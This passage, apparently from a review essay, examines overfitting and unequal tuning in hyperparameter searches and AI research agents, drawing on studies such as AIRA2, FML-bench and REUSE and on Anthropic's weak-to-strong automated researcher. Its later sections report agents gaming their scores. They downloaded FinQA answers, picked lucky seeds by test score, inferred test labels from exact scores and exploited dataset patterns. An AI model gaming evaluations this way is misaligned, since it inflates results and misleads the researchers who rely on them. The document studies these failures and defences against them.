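Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each to find out what made overtuning worse. The searches came from one of the seven studies, which had systematically varied the type of model, the amount of data and the method of validation. The odds of overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. They were about 40% lower when the researchers averaged scores over 25 splits instead of using one. The odds were higher for flexible models, and about five times as high for CatBoost,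 which combines many decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Trying more configurations also raised the odds, but by a diminishing amount, and the fitted curve levels off after about 380.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, also showed that prolonged tuning can increase true error when the search is adaptive. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each one with an optimiser that used earlier results to choose its next step. The average validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, as the optimiser began to fit chance patterns in the 64 examples.

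They also compared two versions of this classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version had two hyperparameters, while the flexible one had a separate scale for every input feature. The flexible version can reproduce the simple one, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. In practice, the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the datasets. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training examples, its error was 16.7%, compared with 22.8% for the flexible version, even though the flexible version had scored better during tuning. An alignment recipe with many settings may carry the same risk, because each added setting is another way to fit the quirks of the validation set.

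These results are compatible with the milder ones from Fregonara and colleagues, who had between 509 and about 11,000 validation items. Cawley and Talbot tuned on 64 examples, and Schneider and colleagues' smallest setting had only 100 validation examples, from a single split of 500.

The evidence on adaptive search is mixed. Schneider and colleagues compared random search with two versions of Bayesian optimisation, which uses all earlier scores to predict which configuration to try next. Over 250 trials, the adaptive methods had slightly higher odds of overtuning, but the relative loss when it occurred was about a quarter smaller. One of them also came significantly closer to the best configuration it had tried than random search did to its own. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the prediction step may smooth out some of the noise in individual scores.

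A 2025 comparison by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn on 64 datasets found that Bayesian optimisation produced a larger gap between validation and test scores than random search, but slightly better test scores. If research agents behave similarly, their reported gains will be more inflated than those of a random search, but the methods they find may still be better. However, an agent that can read failed dialogues and rewrite its training data has many more ways to fit the evaluation set than Bayesian optimisation, which uses only numbers and adjusts a fixed list of settings.

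Tuning can still be worthwhile even when it leads to overtuning. Schneider and colleagues compare two hypothetical teams. One tries a single configuration, with a true error of 35%. The other tries ten and ends at 22% after passing over one with 20%. Only the second team has overtuned, but its model is much better. In their analysis, stopping the search early helped only a little, perhaps because it can also prevent the search from finding something better. Averaging over more splits worked more reliably. It multiplies the number of training runs, so it is one of the remedies that become practical when runs are cheap.

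### Unequal tuning

A new method can also appear better because its inventors tuned it more than the baseline (the existing method they compare it with). Suppose two methods are equally good, and for both, the true quality of random configurations has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the new method gets 100 runs and the baseline gets five, the best of the 100 is on average 7.5 points above a typical configuration and the best of the five is 3.5 points above, so the new method appears to win by 4 points.

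Fresh test questions would not expose this mistake, because the winning configuration really is 4 points better than the one chosen for the baseline and will stay better on new questions. The mistake is concluding that the method caused the difference, when another 95 runs for the baseline would probably have removed it. Unequal tuning therefore differs from selection bias and adaptive overfitting, which both disappear on fresh data from the same source.

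Dodge and colleagues found signs of uneven tuning in a paper that introduced SciTail, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another. The paper reported that its new model beat three others. Dodge and colleagues tuned all four again. The new model needed about 20 random trials to reach its published score, while the simplest baseline needed only two, which suggests that the baseline had received much less tuning. With more trials, all four models clearly beat their published scores, and the best model depended on the number of trials. The original paper didn't describe its tuning, so Dodge and colleagues had to choose the search ranges themselves, and other ranges might have given different results.

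Similar problems have turned up elsewhere. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Brigato, Barz and colleagues on image classification with little training data. Tuning only the learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that keeps a model's parameters small) let a standard baseline beat several specialised methods. Bouthillier and colleagues list recommender systems, neural network pruning and metric learning (training models to judge similarity) as areas where more careful comparisons changed the conclusions.

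Evaluating methods with different procedures can have the same effect as giving them different numbers of runs. Cawley and Talbot used 13 datasets, each with up to 100 splits. A common shortcut among researchers was to tune on the first five splits and reuse the median settings for the rest. When Cawley and Talbot tuned three classifiers separately on every split, the three performed about equally well. When they applied the shortcut to only one of them, it appeared significantly better than the other two.

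Applying the shortcut to every method didn't make the comparison fair either. It helped one of the classifiers significantly more than another on five of the 13 datasets, because it hid the weakness of methods whose tuning was unreliable. Fregonara and colleagues may therefore have seen nearly uniform gains because they tuned every model with the same kind of search. Researchers had adopted the shortcut because separate tuning required too much computation for the computers of 2001. By 2010, Cawley and Talbot could run all their experiments on one workstation, and they saw little reason to keep using the shortcut.

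Cheaper runs could make comparisons between alignment methods fairer if researchers use some of them to tune the baseline. With 400 runs, a team can use 200 to tune each method. But an agent instructed to improve a new method has no reason to tune the baseline unless someone asks it to, and it may compare its 400th attempt with a baseline that still has its published settings.

Matching the number of trials is only an approximate solution. Dodge and colleagues point out that years of experience may already have narrowed the search range for a familiar method, and that one trial can take far more compute for one method than for another. Under their rule for interpreting unequal budgets, a win by the method with the smaller budget stands, because more tuning would only have increased its lead, but a win by the method with the larger budget could be due to the method, the budget or both.

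Readers can apply this rule only if papers report their tuning budgets. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a major 2018 language-processing conference. Of these, 74% reported the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the range of values searched.

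## Controlled experiments with AI agents that do machine learning research

AI research agents allow controlled experiments that are impossible with human researchers, who can't be made to forget a hundred scores or redo ten years of work on ImageNet with a different test set. A fresh copy of an agent has no information about an earlier search except what its prompt contains, so an experimenter can repeat a search thirty times from the same starting point and change only the evaluation set. A program outside the agent's control can keep the test data, determine whether the agent gets exact scores or just a yes or no, and score every candidate on data that the search never uses. Resetting an agent doesn't erase what its language model memorised in training, however, which may include data from a public dataset.

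### Long searches on Kaggle competitions

Early trials suggested that agents overfit when they search for a long time. These trials used MLE-bench, which has agents enter past Kaggle competitions and compares their results with the human leaderboard. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Toledo and colleagues (2025) picked each agent's final submission by its test score instead of its validation score. This raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. Toledo and colleagues also saw results get worse as agents kept searching.

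Choosing by test score produces a medal gap through luck alone, as it did in Fregonara and colleagues' experiment, so the gap by itself doesn't measure overfitting. The decline is more worrying, because a longer search should find solutions at least as good as those from a shorter one. The agents must have replaced good solutions with worse ones.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, tried to find out what it was. Their agent, AIRA2, has eight workers, each with its own graphics processor. A controlling program keeps a collection of solutions and hands a promising one to the next free worker, which changes the code, trains models and submits a new solution. They ran AIRA2 three times on each of 30 competitions, for 72 hours each time.

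In one version, the agents evaluated their own work, as in the earlier studies. They chose how to split the labelled data into training and validation parts, wrote the scoring code and reported the score. In the other version, the experimenters split the labelled data at random before the search and never changed the split:

- The agents could see 80% of the data and used it for training.
- Another 10% guided the search. A separate program scored each solution on these data, and the agents saw the score but not the labels.
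- The last 10% served only to choose the final submission after the search had ended.

The competition's own test set then gave the final result. The table shows the average percentile rank on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place:

| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden splits | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

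On these figures, the hidden splits raised the score by 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72. The paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4, but the table is the better source because it lists the scores behind each difference. In the table, the self-reported version's score fell by only half a point between 24 and 72 hours, with a standard error of about 4 points on each score. It is therefore safer to say that progress stopped than to describe it as peaking early and then declining, as the text does.

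The hidden splits changed several things at once, so this comparison can't identify the cause. To check for overfitting, Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the final submission: by its score on the data that had guided the search, and by its score on the 10% that the search had never used. If solutions had been winning by fitting quirks of the search data, the first method should have led to worse submissions, especially late in the search. But the two methods did almost equally well, and test results kept improving with both. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, not overfitting, caused the earlier decline.

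Noise here refers to two different problems. The first is selection bias, in which a solution can win because its agent happened to pick an easy data split. The second is faulty scoring code. In one competition, an agent's code compared text labels with numbers, which made a standard library function return a perfect score for any predictions. A search that relies on such a score will keep that solution as its best forever. Running more seeds wouldn't reveal the error, because every seed would get the same perfect score.

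The comparison is good evidence that adaptive overfitting didn't stop progress, but it doesn't show that no overfitting occurred. If most of the late solutions descended from earlier ones that suited the search data, choosing among them with fresh data could help only a little. The comparison also measures the quality of the chosen solution, not how much its search score overstated that quality. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting could become a problem when agents have more compute.

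Even so, learning from earlier attempts improved the results. The average rank after 72 hours was 76.0 when the eight workers learned from earlier attempts and 65.2 when they started every solution from scratch. Adaptive search therefore gained almost 11 points on test data that the agents never saw, even after any losses from overfitting.

Hiding the labels protects only against information that leaks through the evaluation. On a second benchmark of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the published record on 11, but after reading the code, Hambardzumyan and colleagues considered only six of these results clean. On FinQA, a question-answering task, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, built a table of the answers, and scored 100% against a previous record of 78%. The clean results were mostly on tasks where agents had to train models from scratch.

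### Validation and test scores on 18 research tasks

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between validation and test scores more directly. Six agents, including Karpathy's autoresearch, ran three times on each of 18 tasks in areas such as fairness, privacy and robustness, for a total of 324 runs. All the agents used the same language model, GPT-5.4, and had 100 steps per run. They saw only validation scores. After the last step, a separate program took the version with the best validation score and tested it once.

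To compare tasks, Zou and colleagues divided most improvements by the full range of the metric, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% counts as 0.10. The agents' average test gains were between 0.13 and 0.19, and their average gaps were between 0.025 and 0.045. Depending on the agent, the gap ranged from 13% to 30% of the test gain.

These gaps are an upper limit on the average overstatement because Zou and colleagues used the absolute difference, so a validation gain that is 0.03 too low adds as much as one that is 0.03 too high. Chance alone would produce a positive gap. But they also counted any test result below the starting point as zero, which hides part of the damage in the worst runs and could make a gap look smaller than it was. Runs with larger gaps did not end with significantly better or worse test results. The study can't show whether the gap widened during the search because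 they tested only the final version.

Autoresearch has no margin for noise, but this did not obviously hurt its results here. Its average test gain of 0.192 almost equalled the best agent's 0.193, and its gap was the third smallest of the six. On average it reached its best validation score at step 91, but the second half of the search contributed only 19% of its gain. Many of the late changes were therefore probably very small, and small changes are the most likely to have been accepted by luck.

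### Passing a method through a short prompt

Arora and Zhang argued that a method with a short description can't have overfitted much. Resettable agents make this easier to test, because an experimenter can control exactly how much one agent tells another. Bertran and colleagues gave separate copies of Claude Opus three roles:

1. An *explorer* edits training code, trains models and receives a validation score for each one, for up to several hundred rounds.
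2. A *compressor* reads the explorer's logs and describes a successful method in at most 32 or 64 tokens.
3. A *reproducer* receives this description and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. It writes its own training script and may not tune the settings.

The reproducer receives the explorer's findings only through the description, so if the reproducer does as well as the explorer, the method has a short description.

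The experiment covered eight datasets, with tasks that included predicting income from census records, judging sentiment, classifying and generating images, modelling language and training a reward model (a model that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer). Apart from the language-modelling text, the validation sets had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples. One description for a sentiment classifier gave only the name of a small public language model, the learning rate, the batch size and a few other settings. For the language-modelling task, the compressor produced its own dense shorthand. A 16-token description preserved that method's performance, but an eight-token description left out the batch size and other details, and performance dropped sharply.

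Bertran and colleagues tested the method at 41 points where an explorer had reached a new best score. Reproducers matched 38 of these scores with 32-token descriptions, and also 38 with 64-token descriptions. The three failures at 32 tokens were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

The criterion for a match was lenient: the explorer's score could be at most 5% better than the reproducer's in relative terms. Reproducers given an empty description averaged 91.1% on the sentiment task, and the explorer in the one-bit experiment on the same data reached 94.3%, which is only 3.5% better. An empty description would therefore have counted as a match for that model, and the same is true of the income task. The gene expression task was more demanding, because empty descriptions led to about 62% accuracy and the one-bit explorer reached 75%. The criterion also couldn't detect an overstatement of one or two points,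 which is about what luck would produce on validation sets of this size.

Scores on a further set of held-out examples are more direct evidence. Neither the explorers nor the reproducers saw these examples. The explorers' validation and held-out scores stayed close together on all eight datasets, even after many rounds of exact feedback.

Bertran and colleagues then replaced the explorer's scores with feedback from the one-bit version of the Ladder. On all eight datasets, with three runs for each kind of feedback, explorers that received one bit did at least as well on held-out data as those that received exact scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly chose between very different methods, whose effects were large enough to detect with yes-or-no feedback.

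If so, a team can hide exact scores from its agents with little downside and gain a guarantee on how far validation accuracy can be from true accuracy. The one-bit Ladder's error bound has a sharper version for accuracies far from 50%. On CIFAR-10, an explorer reached a validation accuracy of 93.9% at its seventh improvement. The sharper bound puts the true accuracy between 91.4% and 95.9%, a range about half as wide as the general formula gives. Across the five classification datasets, validation and held-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

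A one-bit, yes-or-no result may be less adequate when the candidates are close. If an agent is choosing between two learning rates whose scores differ by half a point, the result will mostly reflect luck, and the agent can't see that the scores were close, which exact scores would show.

### Provoking overfitting on purpose

To test whether short descriptions can reveal overfitting, Bertran and colleagues set up conditions that would cause it. They gave explorers the validation examples and labels, and told them that their only objective was to maximize validation accuracy. On several tasks they also sharply reduced the size of the validation set, from 5,000 images to 200 on CIFAR-10 and from 25,000 to 500 on ImageNet. The explorers responded by training on the validation data.

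This time there were 102 points to check, and the descriptions could be up to 128 tokens long. Bertran and colleagues counted an explorer's model as overfitted if its validation score was more than 10% better than its held-out score, and a reproduction as failed if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's:

| Explorer's model | Reproduction failed | Reproduction succeeded |
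|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | 38 | 0 |
| Not overfitted | 6 | 58 |

Every overfitted model failed to reproduce, as did six of the 64 others. The perfect detection rate is mostly to be expected, because a reproducer without access to the validation data should do about as well on it as on any other fresh data. So if an explorer's validation score is more than 10% better than its held-out score, it will nearly always be more than 5% better than the reproducer's score too.

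The experiment also provides little evidence about subtler overfitting. Training on validation examples, a form of contamination, can produce enormous gaps. An agent that sees only scores has much less information to work with. If its search overstated a result by two or three points, the reproduction would normally count as a success. Bertran and colleagues say they did not try to model every subtle form of benchmark overuse.

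Reproduction is still a useful check because it needs no new test items. The reproducer can test their model on the old validation set, and the check takes little more than one extra training run and some model calls. This makes it attractive for alignment benchmarks, where new items are expensive and runs are cheap. But like running extra seeds, reproduction can't correct for a recipe that happens to suit the particular validation questions.

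### Checking every step of a search

Short descriptions are a way to test a finished method. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead examines every *promotion*, when a search replaces its current version with a new candidate. A promotion is false if the candidate is no better than the version it replaces. False promotions can come from selection bias within a round, adaptive dependence on earlier results, and repeated testing, since even a test that is rarely wrong may well make a few mistakes over 200 rounds. Standard corrections for multiple tests address selection and repetition but not adaptive dependence.

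Sun and colleagues' procedure, REUSE, is meant to control all three. It compares each candidate with the current version on the same items and ignores every item on which both succeed or both fail. A candidate that is no better should win at most half of the remaining items on average. If the two versions differ on 100 items, for example, such a candidate would win at least 65 of them at most about 0.2% of the time.

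How small this probability has to be depends on the risk of error the experimenter accepts for the whole search, such as a 5% chance of making any false promotion. REUSE divides that 5% among all the comparisons that could arise. This is feasible because the agent never sees a score from the evaluation set and learns only which candidate, if any, won promotion in each round. For any given sequence of these decisions, the agent's next candidates don't depend on the evaluation set, so an ordinary statistical test is valid for them.

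The remaining task is to count the lists. With K candidates per round and p promotions in the first t − 1 rounds, there are C(t − 1, p) ways to place the promotions and K^p ways to choose the winners. For example, one promotion in three rounds of eight candidates could have happened in 3 × 8 = 24 ways. Each of these histories leads to eight new candidates, so there are 192 possible comparisons in the fourth round. In general, each comparison gets a share of

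0.05 × 1/(t(t + 1)) × 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) ÷ (C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)).

In the example, this is about two in a million. Because of the two fractions in the middle, the shares never add up to more than 5%, however long the search runs. REUSE uses part of each share for the test and the rest to calculate a lower limit on the size of the gain.

### A trial with 200 rounds and 30 seeds

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting forest cover type from 54 measurements of the land. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a standard machine learning program. The search used the same evaluation set of either 2,000 or 10,000 examples in every round, with 30 seeds at each size. They measured each promotion's true effect on 50,000 examples that no method could use.

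They compared REUSE with seven other rules. These are some of the results with 2,000 examples, where the overstatement is the final gain on the evaluation set minus the gain on held-out data:

| Rule for promotion | Promotions in 30 runs | False | True gain in points | Overstatement in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gain, if above zero | 390 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| The same, but new candidates start from one of the four top scorers | 429 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
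| A 5% test for each candidate | 193 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% divided equally among 1,600 tests | 38 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 97 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

The worst rule made 89 false promotions out of 429 (20.7%), and REUSE made none. With 10,000 examples, REUSE again made none out of about 177.

The false promotions did little harm to the final model. Taking the largest gain led to as much true improvement as REUSE did, and overstated the final score by less than half a point. On this evidence, a team that only wants a good final model has little reason to prefer REUSE. REUSE matters more to someone who wants to know which changes helped. If a paper lists thirteen components and two or three do nothing, other researchers will waste time copying the useless ones.

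The result also can't be attributed to the error budget alone, because REUSE used a further 20,000 development examples to screen candidates and let the agent improve a draft on those data before submitting it. The other rules gave the agent scores on the same examples but didn't screen with them. In a follow-up with ten new seeds, REUSE consulted the 2,000 evaluation examples only about four times per run.

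This screening probably explains why REUSE did so much better than dividing the 5% equally, which also made no false promotions. REUSE runs fewer tests, so each can be less strict. An equal division allows each of the 1,600 tests an error probability of 0.003%. If only one screened candidate reaches each test, and half of its share goes to the test, REUSE allows 0.6% for the first test and 0.006% for the fourth after three promotions.

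The test on the evaluation set prevented false promotions that screening alone allowed. Sun and colleagues weakened the screening to let more poor candidates through, using only 500 development examples and a lower threshold. In ten runs with 10,000 evaluation examples, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that brought no true improvement and made 47 promotions, none of them false. Without the final test, the same procedure made six false promotions.

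A true false promotion rate of 3% would still produce zero false promotions out of 97 about one time in twenty. The theoretical guarantee is stronger because it covers the whole run and applies to any agent, however capable, as long as the evaluation set is independent of the search and only the decisions are revealed. The false promotion rates of the other rules are less general because they come from one dataset and a 7-billion-parameter model far weaker than current research agents.

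### The price of certainty

As a search gets longer, the number of possible histories grows and each comparison gets a smaller share of the error budget. The candidate then has to win by more. Sun and colleagues show that the smallest true gain REUSE can reliably detect is about

√( 2d × ln(2/share) / n ),

where n is the number of items and d is the proportion of items on which the two versions get different results. If d is 10%, the formula gives these values in points:

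| Stage of the search | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, eight candidates | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Round 200, eight candidates, no earlier promotions | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Round 200, eight candidates, three earlier promotions | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Fourth test of a single screened candidate, three earlier promotions | 3.1 | 1.4 |

REUSE will usually reject a true gain well below these limits. Failed rounds raise the limit slowly, while promotions raise it faster because each one multiplies the number of possible histories. A version of REUSE that tested one candidate in every round shows the effect. Like the main version, it made no false promotions, but it averaged 1.0 promotions per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, compared with 3.2 and 5.9 for the main version.

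A better formula couldn't remove this drawback entirely. For a broad class of promotion rules, Sun and colleagues prove that the bar has to rise with the length of the search and the number of promotions. If it rises too slowly, an agent that sees only the decisions can eventually get a useless change promoted. Their proof uses scores that can take many values, so it doesn't cover every pass-or-fail test.

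The procedure is much more likely to miss real improvements when the evaluation set is small. Suppose the sycophancy researcher from the earlier example has 200 questions, and the current recipe and a new one get different results on 20 of them. Even with only one screened candidate per test, the new recipe would have to win at least 16 of the 20 to pass the first test, a net gain of 6 points. After three promotions in three tests, it would have to win 19 of the 20 on the fourth, a net gain of 9 points. A real improvement of 3 points would almost never pass.

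The researcher can partly avoid this problem by collecting several small changes and testing them together. In the Covertype trial with 2,000 examples, REUSE gained an average of 2.2 points per promotion, compared with 0.5 for the rule that accepted any gain above zero. But a successful test of a bundle doesn't show that every change in it helped. Checking that requires ablations, which again involve small differences.

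### Why the results differ

The size of the gains relative to the noise explains much of the apparent disagreement. In Bertran and colleagues' gene expression task, explorers went from about 57% to 75% accuracy in about seven improvements, or roughly 3 points each. The validation set had 20,000 examples, so the standard error of a score was about 0.3 points. Noise was unlikely to change which methods won, and one bit of feedback was enough to find them. On Covertype, the rule that accepted any gain above zero improved the score by about half a point per promotion. If two versions differ on 5% of 2,000 examples, the standard error of the difference is also half a point. With gains no larger than the noise, it isn't surprising that about a fifth of the promotions were false.

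When Sun and colleagues increased the evaluation set from 2,000 examples to 10,000, that rule's false promotions fell only from 75 to 71, but the overstatement of the final gain fell from 0.43 points to 0.15. This is probably because, once a search has run out of real improvements, a rule with no margin for noise accepts any candidate that scores slightly higher by chance. A larger set makes these chance gains smaller but not much rarer, so a stricter rule is more effective at preventing false promotions.

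Overfitting was mild in all these experiments when a separate program kept the data and returned only scores or decisions. It was severe when explorers could open the validation set, and AIRA2's agents wasted much of their search when they could choose their own splits and write their own scoring code. The dispute over long searches is therefore mainly about agents that control their own evaluation. Toledo and colleagues' agents had that control, and progress resumed when Hambardzumyan and colleagues removed it.

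Alignment researchers may find it harder to meet these conditions. A research agent studying sycophancy would benefit from reading the dialogues in which the model gave in, not just seeing scores. One solution is to let the agent read failures from a development set and keep the evaluation set behind a program that returns only decisions. Both sets must then be large enough. With only 200 questions in total, the researcher would have to choose between giving the agent enough failures to learn from and keeping enough questions to detect modest improvements.

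## An automated search on one alignment problem: weak-to-strong supervision

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which nine research agents worked for a combined 800 hours on weak-to-strong supervision, the open alignment problem of training a strong model with labels that come only from a weaker one. The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could ask for a test score as often as they liked.

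### The problem and its score

Developers train assistants partly on people's judgements of which answers are better. This works less well when people can't judge a model's output, for example because it is a million lines of complicated code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study the problem with two language models. A small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a large one for the model that people can't fully check:

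1. They fine-tune the weak model, the *teacher*, on correct labels and have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. They fine-tune the strong model, the *student*, on the teacher's labels.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the strong model on correct labels. Its performance is the *ceiling*.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) is the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes:

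PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 65%, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A student that copied all of its teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of 0.

A student can beat its teacher because it probably learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate the task. With plain fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues' largest students often recovered more than half of the gap on standard language tasks, but students usually recovered only about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, later tried several changes to the training method with a half-billion-parameter teacher and found none that consistently helped.

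PGR magnifies noise because it divides by the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling, and this matters in a long search. On 1,000 test items, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 1.4 points. If the teacher and the ceiling are 20 points apart, the standard error of PGR is 0.07, before counting noise in the teacher and ceiling scores.

PGR also can't be calculated without correct labels, which people would not have for a model they can't check. Every score therefore gives the researcher information that the method is supposed to do without. Burns and colleagues found that using correct labels just to choose the best moment to stop training raised PGR by about 0.05 on the chatbot task and 0.15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. They call this cheating and don't count it as a valid method. They also acknowledge that they checked their methods against correct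 labels many times, which is why they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

### Nine agents and two people

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine "automated alignment researchers", agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, has half a billion parameters, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, has four billion. Because the models were so small, each fine-tuning run took less than two hours. The agents ran their search on a chat dataset, where the task is again to predict which of two answers people prefer. They posted their findings to a shared forum and could copy each other's code.

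Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model calls, or $22 per agent-hour.

These scores don't compare people and agents on equal terms. Two people working eight hours a day work 112 hours in a seven-day week, while the agents worked 800. The costs are closer, since 112 hours would cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid experienced researchers in a later study. But the people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the people's code. People also chose a research direction for each agent. The 0.97 is therefore a joint result of people and agents, whereas the people had reached 0.23 before the agents joined.

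Unequal tuning may explain some of the difference. One of the human baselines trained the student only on labels that the teacher was confident about. A similar method from the agents, which reached 0.68, trains first on the more confident half of the labels, then on all of them at half the learning rate. The second phase may account for the higher score, or the agents may have found better settings because they tried more of them. Giving the baseline as many attempts would show which explanation is right.

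Lucky scores can't explain the whole gain, though. For the best of 1,000 equally good methods to score 0.74 too high by chance, the standard error of PGR would have to be about 0.23. With a 20-point gap between teacher and ceiling, the standard error would be that large only if the test set had about 90 items. The chat test data come from four public datasets, so the real set is almost certainly much larger.

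### How the agents searched

Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team got a short, deliberately vague direction, and the other team got none. One direction, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 454*, was to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what a model knows without using labels. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the directed team improved faster and finished with a higher score, but the undirected team still reached almost three times the human score.

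To track the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each one into one of eleven families, then calculated the Shannon entropy. The entropy is 0 if all nine agents work within one family and about 3.2 bits if each works in a different one. Without directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Giving the agents directions largely prevented this.

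With only one team in each condition, the comparison can't establish that variety produced the better score, and Chen and colleagues later found no link between variety and progress. A narrow search even has one advantage, which is that its best score is less inflated by luck, because chance affects the scores of similar methods in much the same way.

An overfitted method might have collected many special-purpose tricks, so Wen and colleagues tracked complexity by lines of code, lines of pseudocode and a rating by Claude. Complexity rose with PGR early in the search, then stayed almost level while PGR kept rising. The agents usually ran extensive ablations as they went, which removed most of the components that did nothing.

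This is a better use of cheap runs than keeping every change that raises the score. It also leaves less room for overfitting, by Arora and Zhang's argument about short descriptions. However, lines of code are a poor measure of how much information a method has taken from the test set. For example, an agent that picks the best of 1,000 seeds adds about ten bits of information to its method without adding any code.

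Some lessons about practice come from development runs that Wen and colleagues didn't validate at full scale. Agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding, testing and training. Without one, they often checked an idea's main assumption with a small experiment before starting a full run. They also did worse when they started from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of these ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and the pool was weighted heavily towards self-training.

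Wen and colleagues also prefer agents that read their training logs over evolutionary search, which keeps and mutates ideas based only on their scores. If a run fails because training became unstable, an evolutionary search may abandon the idea, while an agent can find the fault, change the settings and try again. The drawback is that such an agent has more ways to adapt to what it sees.

These agents seem to have shown better judgement than Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which gave up on promising directions early. This is likely in part because the agents here could use a score to see which ideas worked. Anthropic suggests that testing many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying. If so, this kind of search depends on having a reliable score.

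### Unlimited access to the test score

Wen and colleagues removed all training and test labels from the agents' workspaces. To get a score, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the exact PGR. The same test data guided the search and supplied the final score, and Wen and colleagues write that "essentially our test set is a validation set". AIRA2's agents worked under a similar arrangement, and overfitting did little harm there, but AIRA2's experimenters had another test set that the search never used.

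Wen and colleagues found that limiting the number of submissions stopped the agents from gaming the score only when the cap was about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of searching. Under any looser cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks, which suggests that a few well-chosen submissions are enough to exploit the server. But a cap of ten would leave the agents waiting tens of hours between scores, so they would lose most of the feedback that makes cheap runs useful.

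The one-bit version of the Ladder might suit such a search better because it restricts what each reply reveals, not how many replies an agent gets. An agent would find it much harder to work out individual labels from the scores, but it could still try seed after seed until one beat the record.

### The shortcuts the agents found

Wen and colleagues had tried to make their datasets hard to exploit. In the coding dataset, for instance, where the task is to judge whether a program is correct, they balanced right and wrong programs at every level of difficulty so that difficulty alone would reveal nothing. The agents found other patterns:

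- In the mathematics dataset, where the task is to judge whether a solution is correct, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. One agent therefore ignored the teacher and relied on the most common answer.
- The programs in the coding dataset came from several language models. An agent worked out which programs probably had the same source and which sources were more often right.
- Agents also wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which gave the answer without any help from the teacher or the student.

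All of these raise PGR without any progress on learning from a weak teacher. As with the model that never changes its answers, the score no longer measures the goal. The predictions are correct and would stay correct on fresh items. Running a program is a sensible way to check it, and is a shortcut here only because the experiment stands in for tasks where no such check exists.

Picking lucky seeds is a different kind of failure. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the one with the best test score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. This is selection bias, and the search is also adaptive because each generation builds on the last winner. Some of the gain may be real and would hold up on fresh test items. But even that part depends on selecting with correct labels, as Burns and colleagues did when they chose when to stop training. Someone supervising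 a model they couldn't check wouldn't have those labels.

Agents also used the exact scores to infer the correct labels of the five test items they were least sure about. This is pure adaptive overfitting, because knowing those five labels doesn't help on any other item. The effect is small, since on 1,000 items, getting all five right instead of half of them adds 0.25 percentage points of accuracy, or about 0.01 of PGR with a 20-point gap.

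None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic states that the researchers detected the hacks and disqualified the entries. This is reassuring for cases like the agent that ran the programs, because the hack is visible in the code. Lucky seeds are harder to rule out, because an entry with a seed picked for its score can have exactly the same code as one without. Wen and colleagues used the chat dataset for the main search because it had fewer exploitable patterns, but agents can pick seeds and infer labels on any dataset. To measure how much of the 0.97 comes from these two tricks, someone would have to retrain the winning method with new seeds and score it on fresh chat data.

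### Why new kinds of test items didn't help

Each dataset had two test sets, one similar to the training data and one *out of distribution*, meaning that its items differed in kind. The out-of-distribution mathematics problems came from AIME, an American school competition, and the coding ones were harder than those in the training set. A method that had only learned quirks of the training data should do badly on the out-of-distribution sets.

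On mathematics and coding, Wen and colleagues found that high-PGR methods that exploited patterns in the data still did well on the out-of-distribution items, so testing on those items did not catch the shortcuts.

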